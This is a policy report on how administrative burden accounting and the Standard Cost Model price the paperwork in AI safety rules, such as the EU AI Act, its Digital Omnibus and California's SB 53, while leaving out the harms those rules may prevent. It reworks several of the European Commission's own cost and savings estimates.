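# Administrative burden accounting and the uncounted benefits of AI safety regulation

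## How governments review rules, and what AI safety rules require

Administrative burden accounting is the practice of estimating what it costs firms, citizens and public bodies to do the paperwork the law requires. Governments use the estimates to find expensive rules, and many have set targets for reducing the total. AI safety regulation, a newer body of law, requires companies that build or use artificial intelligence to test and document their systems, report accidents and guard against harm, including, for the most capable systems, catastrophes that have never happened.

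Much of what AI safety laws require counts as paperwork in administrative burden accounting, so it adds to the burden that governments have promised to cut. The same accounts leave out the disasters that the paperwork may help to prevent, which is the basis for the claim that such accounting undervalues AI safety rules. Governments do much more than count paperwork when they review rules, so judging this claim requires a fair description of that work as well as some vocabulary.

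### Assessing a rule and cutting its cost

An impact assessment is a study that officials carry out before proposing a rule. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, describes it as an assessment of the environmental, social and economic impacts of a range of policy options. In the European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual for officials who draft EU laws, the task is to determine what effects each option would have and on whom, and how the options compare. Officials measure those effects against a baseline, which is what would happen without the new rule, so a proper study has to describe the harm that would continue if nobody acted. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission must make an assessment when it expects a proposal to have a major impact,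 and whenever it has a real choice between options.

Officials may use cost-benefit analysis inside an impact assessment or on its own. They list everything that society gains and loses from a rule, price each item where they can, and subtract the costs from the benefits. The European Commission's toolbox lists better health, safety and environmental quality among the direct benefits of regulation, in the same chart as the costs. It also acknowledges that benefits can be harder to measure, because they tend to arrive later and spread across society, while costs often fall on one group of firms that can report what it pays. The toolbox gives fundamental rights and biodiversity as examples of benefits that cannot be priced, and tells officials to use physical units or plain description for these.

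To set a burden-reduction target, a government adds up what existing paperwork costs and chooses a percentage to cut. The European Commission aims to lower the administrative burden by at least 25% for all businesses and 35% for small and medium-sized ones, and to cut recurring costs by €37.5 billion a year before its mandate ends in 2029. The Commission's factsheet *Making Europe simpler and faster* (2025) equates that sum with the 25% cut, which implies a starting total of about €150 billion. It also extends the target from reporting costs to all administrative costs. By the end of July 2026, the Commission estimated the net savings from its proposals and other measures since January 2025 at over €22 billion a year.

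This calculation leaves out a rule's purpose, so a euro saved by abolishing a useless form counts the same as a euro saved by abolishing a report that would have warned of a bank's collapse. Impact assessment and cost-benefit analysis at least require someone to ask what the report was for.

In its toolbox, the European Commission tells officials to assess benefits alongside any estimate of savings, so that a saving does not destroy what the rule was achieving. *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a Commission policy paper published in April, keeps costs and benefits as "a key part" of the shorter, more focused assessments that the Commission now plans. Even for the most urgent proposals, officials must publish some cost-benefit analysis within three months. The Commission also asks the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, to estimate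 the effects of their own major amendments. For administrative costs, it recommends the Standard Cost Model, which multiplies the time a task takes by an hourly rate, the number of firms and the frequency of the task. The proposed template also has a space for benefits, but the paper recommends no method for filling it in.

In *The Commission wants Better Regulation, but for whom?*, the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental campaign groups, complains that the new framework does not systematically account for the costs of policy inaction, such as pollution. The EEB is an interested party, and its complaint is about how fully the Commission counts these costs, since a baseline is already supposed to include them.

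### Burden, cost and compliance

Official terms are narrower than "burden", which people who argue about red tape often use for anything a firm dislikes paying. In an example from the European Commission's toolbox, an air-quality law makes factories keep a register of their emissions and keep those emissions below a limit. The register is an information obligation, a legal duty to produce, keep or hand over information. Keeping it doesn't change how the factory works, but meeting the limit may mean buying filters.

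Suppose a factory spends 100 hours a year on the register, at €40 an hour. Its *administrative cost* is €4,000. If its engineers would have spent 60 of those hours recording emissions anyway, to keep the plant running well, those hours count as business as usual. The other 40 hours, or €1,600, are the *administrative burden*, which the factory bears solely because of the law. If the filters cost €50,000 a year, the *compliance cost*, which covers everything the factory spends directly on obeying the law, is €54,000. These figures leave out the illnesses that the filters prevent and the register's value to an inspector checking whether the filters work.

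Separating administrative burden from business as usual takes judgement. According to the toolbox, most businesses would keep accounts even if no law required it, but they would not necessarily print the calorie content of all their products. Official usage is also loose. The EU's target refers to administrative burden, but the Commission states the sum it wants to cut as administrative costs.

In the study of public administration, "administrative burden" also means the effort, confusion and stigma that people face when they deal with the state, for instance when they apply for a benefit. This report does not address the questions in that literature.

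### Expected loss, tail risk and the value of a statistical life

To weigh a prevented harm against a cost, an analyst must price something that may never happen. The usual measure is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If an industrial accident has a 1-in-10 chance of happening in any year and would cause €50 million in damage, the expected loss is 0.1 × €50 million = €5 million a year. A rule that halved the chance would be worth €2.5 million a year, and on this reasoning society should accept it if it costs less than that.

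A disaster with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year and damage of €50 billion has the same expected annual loss as the accident, €5 million (0.0001 × €50 billion). This is a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Over ten years, the accident will happen about once and give officials a damage figure to work from, but there is a 99.9% chance that the disaster will not happen. An analyst who relied on ten years of records would probably enter a sensible benefit for the rule against accidents and zero for the rule against disaster.

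When the harm is death, the analyst also needs the value of a statistical life, which is calculated by adding up what many people would pay for a slightly lower risk of dying. If a million people would each pay €35 for a measure that lowers their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay €35 million. On average the measure would prevent ten deaths, so each death avoided is worth €35 million ÷ 10 = €3.5 million. The European Commission's toolbox reports roughly the same figure from a review of valuation studies by the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries. Researchers estimate what people would pay from questionnaires or from behaviour, for example by comparing the prices of quiet and noisy houses. The toolbox notes that analysts generally trust behaviour more, though there is no behaviour to study when something is so new that nobody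 has yet had to make a choice about it.

An event that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring each year and would kill 1,000 people has an expected cost in lives of 0.001 × 1,000 × €3.5 million, or €3.5 million a year, if each life is valued at €3.5 million. The calculation is simple, but for a new technology the probability is hard to estimate.

### What AI safety rules ask of firms

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages and vary by type of AI. Its longest list of duties covers high-risk systems, which are those used for purposes the Act specifies, such as sorting job applicants or acting as a safety component in a regulated product. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the Act, summarises these duties as requirements on data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness.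 A company that supplies a high-risk system has information obligations: it must keep technical documentation, build in automatic logs, write instructions for users, report serious incidents and, in many cases, enter the system in an EU database. It must also use suitable training data, design the system so that a person can supervise it, and make it accurate and secure. These duties are of a different kind because they change the product.

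Hardly any of these requirements apply yet. The simplifying law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, it postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate part of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025. All developers of these models must provide some documentation. Developers have more duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them,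 which includes deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses, and document the results. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act lets the Commission fine them from 2 August 2026.

California's law is closer still to pure disclosure, and it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main duties apply only to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and then follow it. They must also publish a report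 on each new model by the time they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. They must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns.

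The Californian law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law therefore targets tail risk, and it works almost entirely through documents. EU targets do not cover Californian statutes, but an analyst who applied the European definitions to this one would class nearly every duty as an information obligation.

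Testing is hard to classify. The European Commission's toolbox counts monitoring and assessment as administrative activities when a firm needs them to generate required information. On that reading, the administrative burden includes the cost of evaluating a frontier model in order to document the results, as well as the cost of writing them up. It excludes the cost of retraining the model because it failed, or of securing the computers that hold it, just as it excludes the cost of the factory's filters. However, leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities, and whatever they would do without the law is business as usual, which reduces the burden attributed to the law. It should also reduce the claimed benefit, because the law did not cause tests that would have happened anyway.

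The Standard Cost Model multiplies the cost per firm by the number of firms, and only a few companies train models on this scale. If ten developers each spent €2 million a year on reports, they would add €20 million to the EU's total, about 0.05% of the €37.5 billion that the Commission wants to remove. The burden count includes frontier rules, but an official seeking large savings would start with duties that reach thousands of firms, so the high-risk rules are a much more likely target.

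These duties can be important even though they take the form of paperwork. The European Commission's toolbox gives the example of banks' reports on their large exposures, which are highly burdensome for the banks but vital for the authorities. Without these reports, supervisors would have to send in more inspectors to get the same information. An incident report from an AI developer could serve a similar purpose if someone at the AI Office reads it and can act on it.

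### Three questions inside one claim

The claim that burden accounting undervalues AI safety rules depends partly on whether the methods leave out benefits. A burden count leaves them out by design, because it measures only costs. An impact assessment should include them, but it may put a monetary value on the costs and only describe a benefit in words. Only examining real assessments can show how often this happens. Burden counts can also leave out costs. In the technical annex to its reduction target, the UK government counts direct annual costs, such as time spent on forms, and excludes second-order effects, such as changes in behaviour. The count therefore omits the loss when a rule leads a firm to drop a useful product, as well as the benefit when a rule prevents an accident.

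Leaving benefits out of a burden figure does little damage when ministers read the figure next to a proper account of what the rule achieves, but it may do a lot when the figure itself is the target. Finding out whether the omission changes decisions requires evidence of what governments did with their figures, which is harder to find than the figures themselves.

Officials would struggle to estimate the benefits credibly even if they tried. Calculating the expected loss from an AI catastrophe requires a probability, and there is no series of past cases from which to estimate one. Officials would also need to estimate how much a given rule lowers that probability. If one official puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the first official's estimate of the benefit is ten times larger, and neither has a record that could settle the disagreement.

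## How the Standard Cost Model works and what it leaves out

The Standard Cost Model (SCM) turns a law into a list of office tasks and prices the time they take. Officials list the law's information obligations and split each one into tasks, such as reading the guidance, finding the figures and filling in the form. Consultants then ask firms how long the tasks take and who does them. Jacopo Torriti's book chapter *The Standard Cost Model* describes these interviews. The consultants speak to about three firms for each type of business and settle on a time for a "normally efficient" one, which handles its paperwork neither better nor worse than anyone could reasonably expect. Wages usually come from national statistics, with an addition for overheads. If firms hire an accountant for part of the work, the consultants add the accountant's fee.

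The rest is multiplication:

annual cost = hours × hourly cost × number of firms × times per year

If a task takes five hours at €15 an hour, and 50,000 firms must do it twice a year, it costs 5 × €15 × 50,000 × 2 = €7.5 million a year. Officials add up the costs of every obligation in the law to get the law's administrative cost. They then subtract the cost of work that firms would do anyway to get the administrative burden.

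The formula has no term for the value of the information. Torriti points out that it also excludes equipment costs, fees paid to the state, and the innovation that firms lose while their staff do unproductive work.

The officials behind the method call its results indicative rather than statistically representative. Three interviews can show that a task takes days rather than minutes, which is enough to identify the most costly forms, but they are a weak basis for estimating a national total.

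### Pricing one duty in the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission applied this arithmetic to a duty in the AI Act that it proposed to drop. Providers can judge an AI system exempt from the Act's high-risk rules if it works in an area listed as high-risk but does only minor jobs there, such as preparatory tasks. The original Act still required them to register each exempt system in an EU database. The accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates what firms would save if the duty were dropped.

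| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 222,750 | Data: 13.5% of the EU's 1.65 million firms with ten or more employees |
| Share that also develop AI | One third | Assumption |
| Share of those with high-risk systems | 10% | Assumption, from the middle of a 5–15% range |
| Share of those that are exempt | 20% | Assumption, given as a maximum |
| Time to register | 2.5 hours | Assumption, given as a maximum |
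| Hourly cost | €40 | Data: €37.19 in 2020, rounded up |
| Frequency | Once a year | Implied by the result |

The number of firms is 222,750 ÷ 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1,485, and the saving is 1,485 × 2.5 × €40 = €148,500 a year.

Only the number of firms that use AI and the hourly cost are based on statistics. The Commission cites no survey or interviews for the other inputs, and the estimated saving is proportional to each of them. If 5% of developers are in the high-risk group, the saving falls to €74,250, and if 15% are, it rises to €222,750. The Commission treats its number of firms as an upper limit, but the underlying statistics exclude firms with fewer than ten employees, which could include many AI start-ups. It also counts the saving as recurring every year, although a provider registers a system only once. An annual saving is correct only if the average firm in the group launches a new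 exempt system each year.

These doubts hardly matter for the EU's burden target. Even if the true saving were ten times the estimate, it would be only 0.004% of the €37.5 billion the Commission wants to cut.

The register's value matters more, but the calculation leaves it out. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt, and the register shows the authorities which providers have claimed an exemption, so that they can check those decisions. The Commission argued for dropping the duty because exempt systems pose no significant risk, but this is true only if their providers judged correctly. The estimated saving would be €148,500 whether inspectors used the register to catch a hundred wrongly exempted systems a year or none.

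The deal between the Parliament and the Council kept the requirement that providers register these systems, The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Legislators reduced the cost by shortening what providers have to enter, according to the European Parliament's summary of the adopted text, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

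### From a Dutch count to a European target

The SCM comes from the Netherlands, where growth was modest and unemployment high in the mid-1990s, and critics blamed regulation for holding firms back. As Torriti recounts in *Standard Cost Model* (2012), a committee of business people led by a former head of Shell persuaded the government to measure paperwork systematically. In 2000 the government set up a watchdog, Actal, to press ministries for cuts. By 2002 the burden had fallen by only about €1 billion, or 6 to 7%, since 1994, and new laws were adding to it.

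The Dutch government then became the first to adopt a 25% reduction target. The Dutch Ministry of Finance, in *Frequently asked questions regarding the Standard Cost Model* (2004), put the total burden at €16.4 billion, so a quarter of it was just over €4 billion a year. The ministry also relied on a forecast that the cut would raise GDP by 1.5%. According to Torriti, the net reduction had passed €4 billion by the end of 2007.

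The 25% figure spread even though it had no basis in the measurement. An SCM total measures what paperwork costs, but not how much of it a country can do without.

Britain copied the Dutch method in 2005. Its consultants used 8,500 interviews and 200 expert panels to price 20,000 information obligations. Their total was about £14 billion a year, or 1.4% of GDP, and the government promised to cut a quarter of it by 2010. Officials realised only towards the end that the total included work that firms would do anyway. By then they could not recheck all 20,000 obligations, so they applied a rough correction to about 300.

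The European Commission dates its version of the method to October 2005 (*The EU 'Standard Cost Model'*, 2009). In March 2007, EU leaders endorsed a 25% cut by 2012 in the burden EU laws place on business. To help, the Commission appointed 15 advisers under Edmund Stoiber, a former prime minister of Bavaria. *Cutting Red Tape in Europe* (2014), the final report of the High Level Group on Administrative Burdens, describes how the programme worked and its results.

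Consultants gathered data from firms in six member states, added existing figures from four others, and extrapolated to the remaining 17. They measured about a fifth of the obligations through interviews and workshops and left the rest to expert estimates. The programme eventually covered 72 laws with an estimated burden of €123.8 billion a year. By 2014 the EU had adopted changes worth €33.4 billion, or 27%. That percentage loosely treats the full €123.8 billion as burden, but a chart from the consultants, which the group reprints, gives €124 billion as the administrative cost and only €102 billion as the burden.

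When the programme ended, the Stoiber group wanted a new target that covered regulatory costs in general and counted additions as well as cuts. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, traces the Commission's steps from the 2007 target to "regulatory budgeting" in 2021 and "stress testing" in 2025. The percentages in the current target come from a pledge by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Eurochambres (2024), which represents chambers of commerce, welcomed the pledge as a promise to cut *reporting obligations* by 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms. The target now covers all administrative costs, and by July 2026 the Commission's estimated savings had reached nearly three-fifths of it.

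### When a count becomes a limit

In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980 instead requires federal agencies to estimate burden in hours. Before asking ten or more people the same questions, an agency must estimate how long they will need to answer and get approval from the White House budget office. The agency must also explain how it will use the answers, which the SCM formula does not consider, but nobody has to put a value on that use.

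British officials have used a wider measure, the equivalent annual net direct cost to business. It subtracts any direct gains to firms from a rule's direct costs to them, and spreads the result over the years the rule applies. It therefore includes the cost of a factory's chimney filters as well as the cost of keeping its emissions register. It does not count the benefit of cleaner air to the factory's neighbours, because it covers only direct effects on businesses.

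In 2011 Britain combined this measure with a "one in, one out" policy, which required a department that imposed a new cost on business to remove an equal one. The European Commission tried its own version on ten initiatives in 2021. President Trump's Executive Order 14192, of January 2025, directed US agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they issued a new one, and to bring the total cost of that year's new rules, after repeals, well below zero. The order covers far more than paperwork, but it limits only costs, so a rule that would save many lives gets no larger allowance than one that would save none.

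Under a limit of this kind, leaving out benefits can lead a ministry to scrap useful rules. Suppose a ministry wants a safety rule that would cost firms €10 million a year and prevent €50 million of harm. Under "one in, one out", it must save firms €10 million elsewhere. It has a useless form that costs firms €3 million, and a report that costs them €8 million but helps inspectors prevent €20 million of harm. Without the limit, the ministry would adopt the rule, scrap the form and keep the report, for a net gain of 50 − 10 + 3 = €43 million a year. To satisfy the limit, it must also scrap the report, which reduces the net gain to 50 − 10 + 3 + 8 − 20 = €31 million, even though the burden account would show a saving of €1 million.

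If the ministry had found €10 million of useless forms, the limit would have done no damage. It might even have helped, because officials have little reason to look for useless forms unless someone requires them to. The Stoiber group recommended offsetting, arguing that it keeps existing laws under review and makes officials set priorities. Whether a limit is harmless depends on how much useless paperwork is left, which a burden count does not measure. If officials remove the most useless forms first, each round of cuts should make the next one riskier.

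### Objections to the method and its targets

Torriti's first objection to the SCM is that firms, or at least large ones, may not put the time they save to productive use. Governments assume they will when they expect burden cuts to raise growth. But a large firm does not reorganise because it has two fewer forms to fill in each year, and if its staff keep the same jobs, little of the saving is realised.

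Consultants also price each obligation as if every firm obeyed it. Torriti cites British research in which 42% of businesses failed to comply with some part of food safety law. The Stoiber group came across an extreme case in transport. Officials had credited the removal of one law with saving €114.7 million a year, but later learned that member states had never implemented that law.

Averages and national totals also hide how the burden varies with firm size. Paperwork that costs €600 a year takes 0.01% of turnover at a firm with annual sales of €6 million, but 2% at a firm with sales of €30,000. Businesses can raise this objection as readily as their critics, since a modest total can conceal real hardship for the smallest firms.

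Torriti's political argument, which bears more directly on safety rules, is that adding a cost method to the Commission's impact assessment guidelines could push policy further towards deregulation. In 2000, under Commission president Romano Prodi, "better regulation" was meant to improve social and environmental protection in EU law. By 2006, under José Manuel Barroso, it had become a campaign to repeal or simplify 222 basic laws. The evidence that the method could add to this shift is mostly timing. By Torriti's account, the Commission was responding to complaints from business, and its interest in paperwork would fade when the complaints did. The SCM may have served a policy that already had support, which makes its influence hard to isolate.

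Four members of the Stoiber group, from consumer, trade union, environmental and public health organisations, had a more specific complaint. The group adopted its recommendations in 2014 by 11 votes to 3, and the fourth dissenter had missed the vote. In *Stoiber prescribing the wrong medicine* (2014), a press release from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and its allies, the four opposed a target for regulatory costs, the offsetting of new burdens, and exemptions for small firms. Heidi Rønne, the trade union member, supported cutting unnecessary regulation but pointed out that someone must first identify what is unnecessary. Monique Goyens, BEUC's director general, accused the group of ignoring the costs to society when governments fail to regulate.

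The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2014) added that a "one in, one out" rule would block a new law, however important, until an existing one was removed.

Goyens's charge goes a little too far, because the Stoiber group had also asked for a common EU method of measuring both benefits and costs, and for a yearly statement of the net cost or benefit of new proposals. But its recommended target covered only costs, so officials could have met it without looking at any measurement of benefits. The ETUC's position also has a weakness, because it complained that impact assessments neglect social and environmental effects but opposed an independent body to check them, where it could have raised that complaint.

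### The same goal at a lower cost

Defenders of the SCM reply that it is meant to help officials find a cheaper way to reach a goal legislators have chosen, not to judge the law itself. Impact assessment, they argue, deals with whether the goal is worth its cost. The Stoiber group wrote that the cuts in the 2007 programme were "not designed to affect the basic design of the underlying legislation". The Commission defended its 2025 digital proposals in similar terms, promising cheaper compliance that "delivers on the same objectives".

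The record of the 2007 programme largely supports this defence. Making it easier for firms to send invoices electronically accounted for an estimated €18.8 billion of the €33.4 billion in savings. An electronic invoice can carry the same details as a paper one, so tax inspectors need not lose any information. Tax, customs and company law together produced about 86% of the savings. Environmental law accounted for less than 1% of the measured burden, although firms thought its share was much higher, so the figures offered little support for weakening environmental protection. The paperwork for food safety grew by 1.9%.

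The defence holds when everyone who needs the information still gets it in time to use it. Dropping a duty changes society's net benefit by the cost saved minus the benefit lost. Dropping a duplicate form loses no benefit, so the SCM figure equals the net gain, apart from measurement error. The defence also covers the Commission's plan to let firms report cybersecurity incidents through one channel, instead of separately under several laws, as long as each authority still receives what it needs.

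Exemptions are harder to defend in this way. The Stoiber group suggested letting member states exempt the smallest companies from EU accounting and auditing rules, which it expected would save up to €6.3 billion a year. An exempt company may produce fewer accounts, rather than the same accounts more cheaply, so a supplier deciding whether to give it credit may have less information. The exemption could still be sensible, because few people depend on a very small firm's accounts, but that is a judgement about benefits and the SCM cannot support it.

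The defence fails when the paperwork is itself the safeguard. Removing the register of exempt AI systems would have saved money by taking information away from inspectors, who would then have had to find the systems some other way, if they found them at all. The €148,500 saved would have been a net gain only if the register was worth less than that each year. The Commission gave a reason to think it was, but no estimate. Legislators instead chose to shorten the register entry, which fits the defence better if inspectors could do without the removed fields. A proposal to abolish serious-incident reports would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because authorities rely on those reports to learn that something has gone wrong.

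The defence also weakens as the targets widen. Stoiber's group defended a programme that dealt only with information, and then advised the Commission to target "unnecessary compliance costs" as well. Those include the cost of the factory's filters. A cheaper filter that works equally well achieves the same goal, but officials can establish that it does only by measuring what comes out of the chimney.

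## What official reviews of AI rules counted

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it published a study of what the rules would cost firms. It published another in November 2025, when it proposed amending the Act. Both times, officials put the costs or savings in euros and described the protection in words. The studies explain how officials reached their figures, but not what influenced the decisions, since a minister may have cared more about one paragraph on safety than about any of the sums. The changes legislators made to the 2025 proposal give some indirect evidence of what influenced them.

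### The AI Act's impact assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options, ranging from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for all AI. The Commission preferred compulsory requirements for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

The cost estimates used the Standard Cost Model. They took the time for each task from a German reference table and applied it to an average AI system, assumed to cost €170,000 to develop. Meeting the data requirements would cost €2,763 per system, documentation €4,390 and providing information €3,627, or about €10,800 in all. Officials expected firms to do around a third of this work anyway by 2025, which left an extra cost of €6,000 to €7,000.

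To scale the cost for one system up to the whole EU, they treated compliance as 4–5% of development costs and applied that to a high forecast of AI investment in 2025, €65 billion, which gave about €3 billion. They then assumed that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk, which reduced the total to €150–450 million. The Commission reported a range of €100–500 million a year. Checks by outside assessors, which only some high-risk systems need, would add about €100 million.

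The Commission called the compliance estimate a theoretical maximum, because a firm that already takes a required precaution pays nothing extra for it. But the total leaves out the cost of staff to supervise high-risk systems, which could be larger. Firms that use these systems may need to spend an estimated €5,000 to €8,000 a year each on supervision. If ten firms used the same system, that could come to €50,000 to €80,000 a year in total, many times what the supplier spends on compliance. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, also noted that the Commission had excluded some categories of cost from the study it mainly relied on.

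Officials made no comparable calculation for the benefits. In the chapter on safety, they argued that the risks of death, injury and damage would fall because more systems would have to meet requirements designed for AI. In the chapter on fundamental rights, they expected better data and documentation to reduce discrimination and help courts enforce existing law. Neither chapter includes an estimate of how many injuries or unfair decisions the Act would prevent. When comparing the options, officials scored each one's effectiveness with plus signs, from one for "partially better" than no action to three for "much better".

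Officials also rated each option's efficiency, which they defined as its ratio of costs to benefits. They judged the rules for high-risk systems cost-effective because the rules would have a "strong positive impact on those applications where it is most needed" at moderate cost. They rejected rules for all AI, which would cost about €3 billion, plus €1–3 billion for outside checks, and would mostly cover systems that pose little risk.

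That comparison is reasonable even without an estimate of the benefit in euros. If extending a rule multiplies its cost and adds little protection, officials can see that the extension is a bad idea. But to decide whether the narrower rule is worth €600 million a year, or whether a stricter version would be worth €1 billion, they need some idea of how much protection each version provides.

The Commission gave one large benefit in euros, in a footnote citing research for the European Parliament. The research suggested that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030, compared with separate national rules. This forecast covers economic growth, not the value of avoiding accidents or discrimination. If officials had compared it with the costs, it would have far exceeded them, and the result would have depended almost entirely on one speculative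 forecast.

The Commission also did not put a monetary value on some losses. It accepted that investors might move towards AI that the Act didn't cover, and that some products might no longer be worth selling. Its example was recruitment software that would be profitable only if the supplier did not have to stop it from discriminating against women. Officials wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business in that case. They did not estimate how much useful innovation the Act might prevent.

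The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticised the EU's supporting study for stopping at total compliance costs. It listed effects the study had missed, including consumer trust, the impact of banning some systems, market uncertainty and the particular difficulties of small firms. Some of these would count in favour of regulation and others against it, so a fuller account would not necessarily have made the AI Act look better.

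### What the Commission's own reviewers asked for

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), a Commission body that checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. It found that officials had not explained how the Act would fit with other planned laws, such as those on liability, or properly set out what the options contained. It also asked how large the costs would be for the systems the Act covered, and whether they would keep small firms out of the market.

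Officials rewrote the draft, and the Board approved it in 2021. The Board's one remaining criticism was that officials had still not justified their cost figures or given sources for them.

The second opinion has an attached table of benefits from the revised draft. Officials labeled the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights "Not quantifiable", and the increase in trust and legal certainty "Not directly quantifiable". The first label meant that a benefit was impossible to calculate, such as the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. The second meant that officials could in theory calculate the benefit with much more data or many assumptions.

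Putting safety and rights on the same line hid the fact that the Commission's toolbox gives a value for a death avoided, while there is no accepted price for a violation of someone's right to equal treatment. For safety, officials mainly lacked an estimate of how many deaths and injuries the Act would prevent. That estimate would have needed many assumptions, but so did the cost estimate, which depends on guesses about future investment and the share of systems that would be high-risk.

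The Board did not ask in either opinion for an estimate of the harm the Act would prevent. It did care about the Act's purpose. In the first opinion, it asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in systems that change and behave unpredictably, and what success would look like. It also told officials to justify their list of duties. Perhaps it pressed harder on costs because better evidence was easier to get for them. The process led officials to improve the cost figures, but they still described the benefits only in words.

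The AI Act became law despite this, but as a result, the Commission had an official figure for the costs of compliance and none for its benefits when it revisited the Act in 2025.

### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission carried out no impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus on AI. It said that its amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt notes that not everyone accepted this. Instead of an assessment, the Commission published the staff document that contains the estimate for registering exempt systems. The complete list of savings follows.

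| Proposed change | Saving per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| End firms' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | 222,750 firms × €1,000 |
| Delay the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 |
| Reduce paperwork for "small mid-caps", firms just too big to count as small or medium-sized | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms × €2,000 |
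| Drop the registration of exempt systems | €0.15 million | 1,485 firms × €100 |
| Total | €297.2–433.2 million | |

AI literacy means that staff know enough about AI to use it properly. The duty to ensure it accounts for between half and three-quarters of the total, depending on which end of the range one uses, and that estimate depends almost entirely on the €1,000 figure. Legislators added the duty while negotiating the original Act, so the 2021 assessment contained no estimate of its cost. The European Commission instead used a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. The survey received 44 responses, nearly half from companies with more than 750 employees.

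About 36% of those who answered the question on literacy put their extra annual cost at €10,000 or less, and about 28% gave higher figures, in a few cases above €100,000. If each answer is counted as the midpoint of its range, and the highest range as €100,000, the average among those who gave a figure would be about €27,000. The Commission did not use this reconstruction. It settled on an average of up to €1,000, reasoning that training costs less in small firms, which were under-represented in the survey, and that many firms would train their staff without a legal duty.

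Both reasons for using a lower figure are good, but neither justifies €1,000 specifically. At €500 the saving would be €111 million, and at €2,000 it would be €446 million, more than the upper estimate for the whole package. The Commission also extended its estimate to 2030, projecting savings of up to €1.24 billion if three-quarters of firms were using AI by then.

The Commission also found that the duty "does not achieve its objective", and proposed that governments encourage training instead. If that worked, some firms would still spend part of the money listed in the table as saved. Otherwise, firms would save the full amount, but some of their staff would understand AI less well.

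### Reworking the 34%

The Commission argued that delaying the high-risk rules would save money because compliance would cost more if the rules took effect before harmonised standards were ready. These standards are technical specifications that show firms how to comply, and authorities presume that firms that follow them have met the law. The standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, and many member states were late in appointing authorities.

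In the same survey, 20% of respondents expected the lack of standards to raise their costs by more than 80%. Another 13.33% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 26.67% expected a rise of 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34% from these answers but did not show the steps.

The figure can be reconstructed by taking the middle of each range, 80% for the top group, and zero for everyone who gave no figure:

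0.20 × 80 + 0.1333 × 65 + 0.2667 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

On this reconstruction, the average wrongly counts the 40% of firms that didn't know how much their costs would rise as expecting no increase, which makes the burden look smaller. Leaving them out raises the average from 34% to about 57% (34 ÷ 0.6) and the saving from €68–204 million to roughly €113–340 million.

The percentages also suggest that very few firms answered the question. They fit 15 or 30 respondents but not 44, so between 9 and 18 firms probably supplied the figures used to calculate the average. These firms had volunteered to prepare early, which may have made them better informed than most, but they also had an interest in the outcome.

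The Commission calculated the saving by applying the 34%, which came from a handful of survey answers, to its 2021 estimates for compliance and verification. Those estimates total €200–600 million a year and rested mostly on assumptions. In 2021 the Commission had called the compliance part a theoretical maximum, and in 2025 it acknowledged that there were still no reliable calculations because most of the Act did not yet apply.

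The table lists this saving as annual, although the delay is temporary. The proposal allowed at most 16 extra months for listed uses such as hiring and 12 for AI in regulated products. At the Commission's rate, a 16-month delay would save €91–272 million in total. The saving would then stop because firms would have their standards. If the standards were still missing by then, firms would face the extra cost. To its credit, the Commission counted as a saving only the extra cost of complying without standards, not the whole cost of the postponed rules.

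The entry for small mid-caps appears to contain a clear error. The Commission started with 38,000 such firms and wrote that 41% of large companies use AI, that a third of those also develop it and that the Act affects 10% of the developers. That gives about 520 firms. The published figure of 1,250 is close to the result without the 41% step. Correcting it would reduce the saving from €2.5 million to about €1 million, which hardly affects the total.

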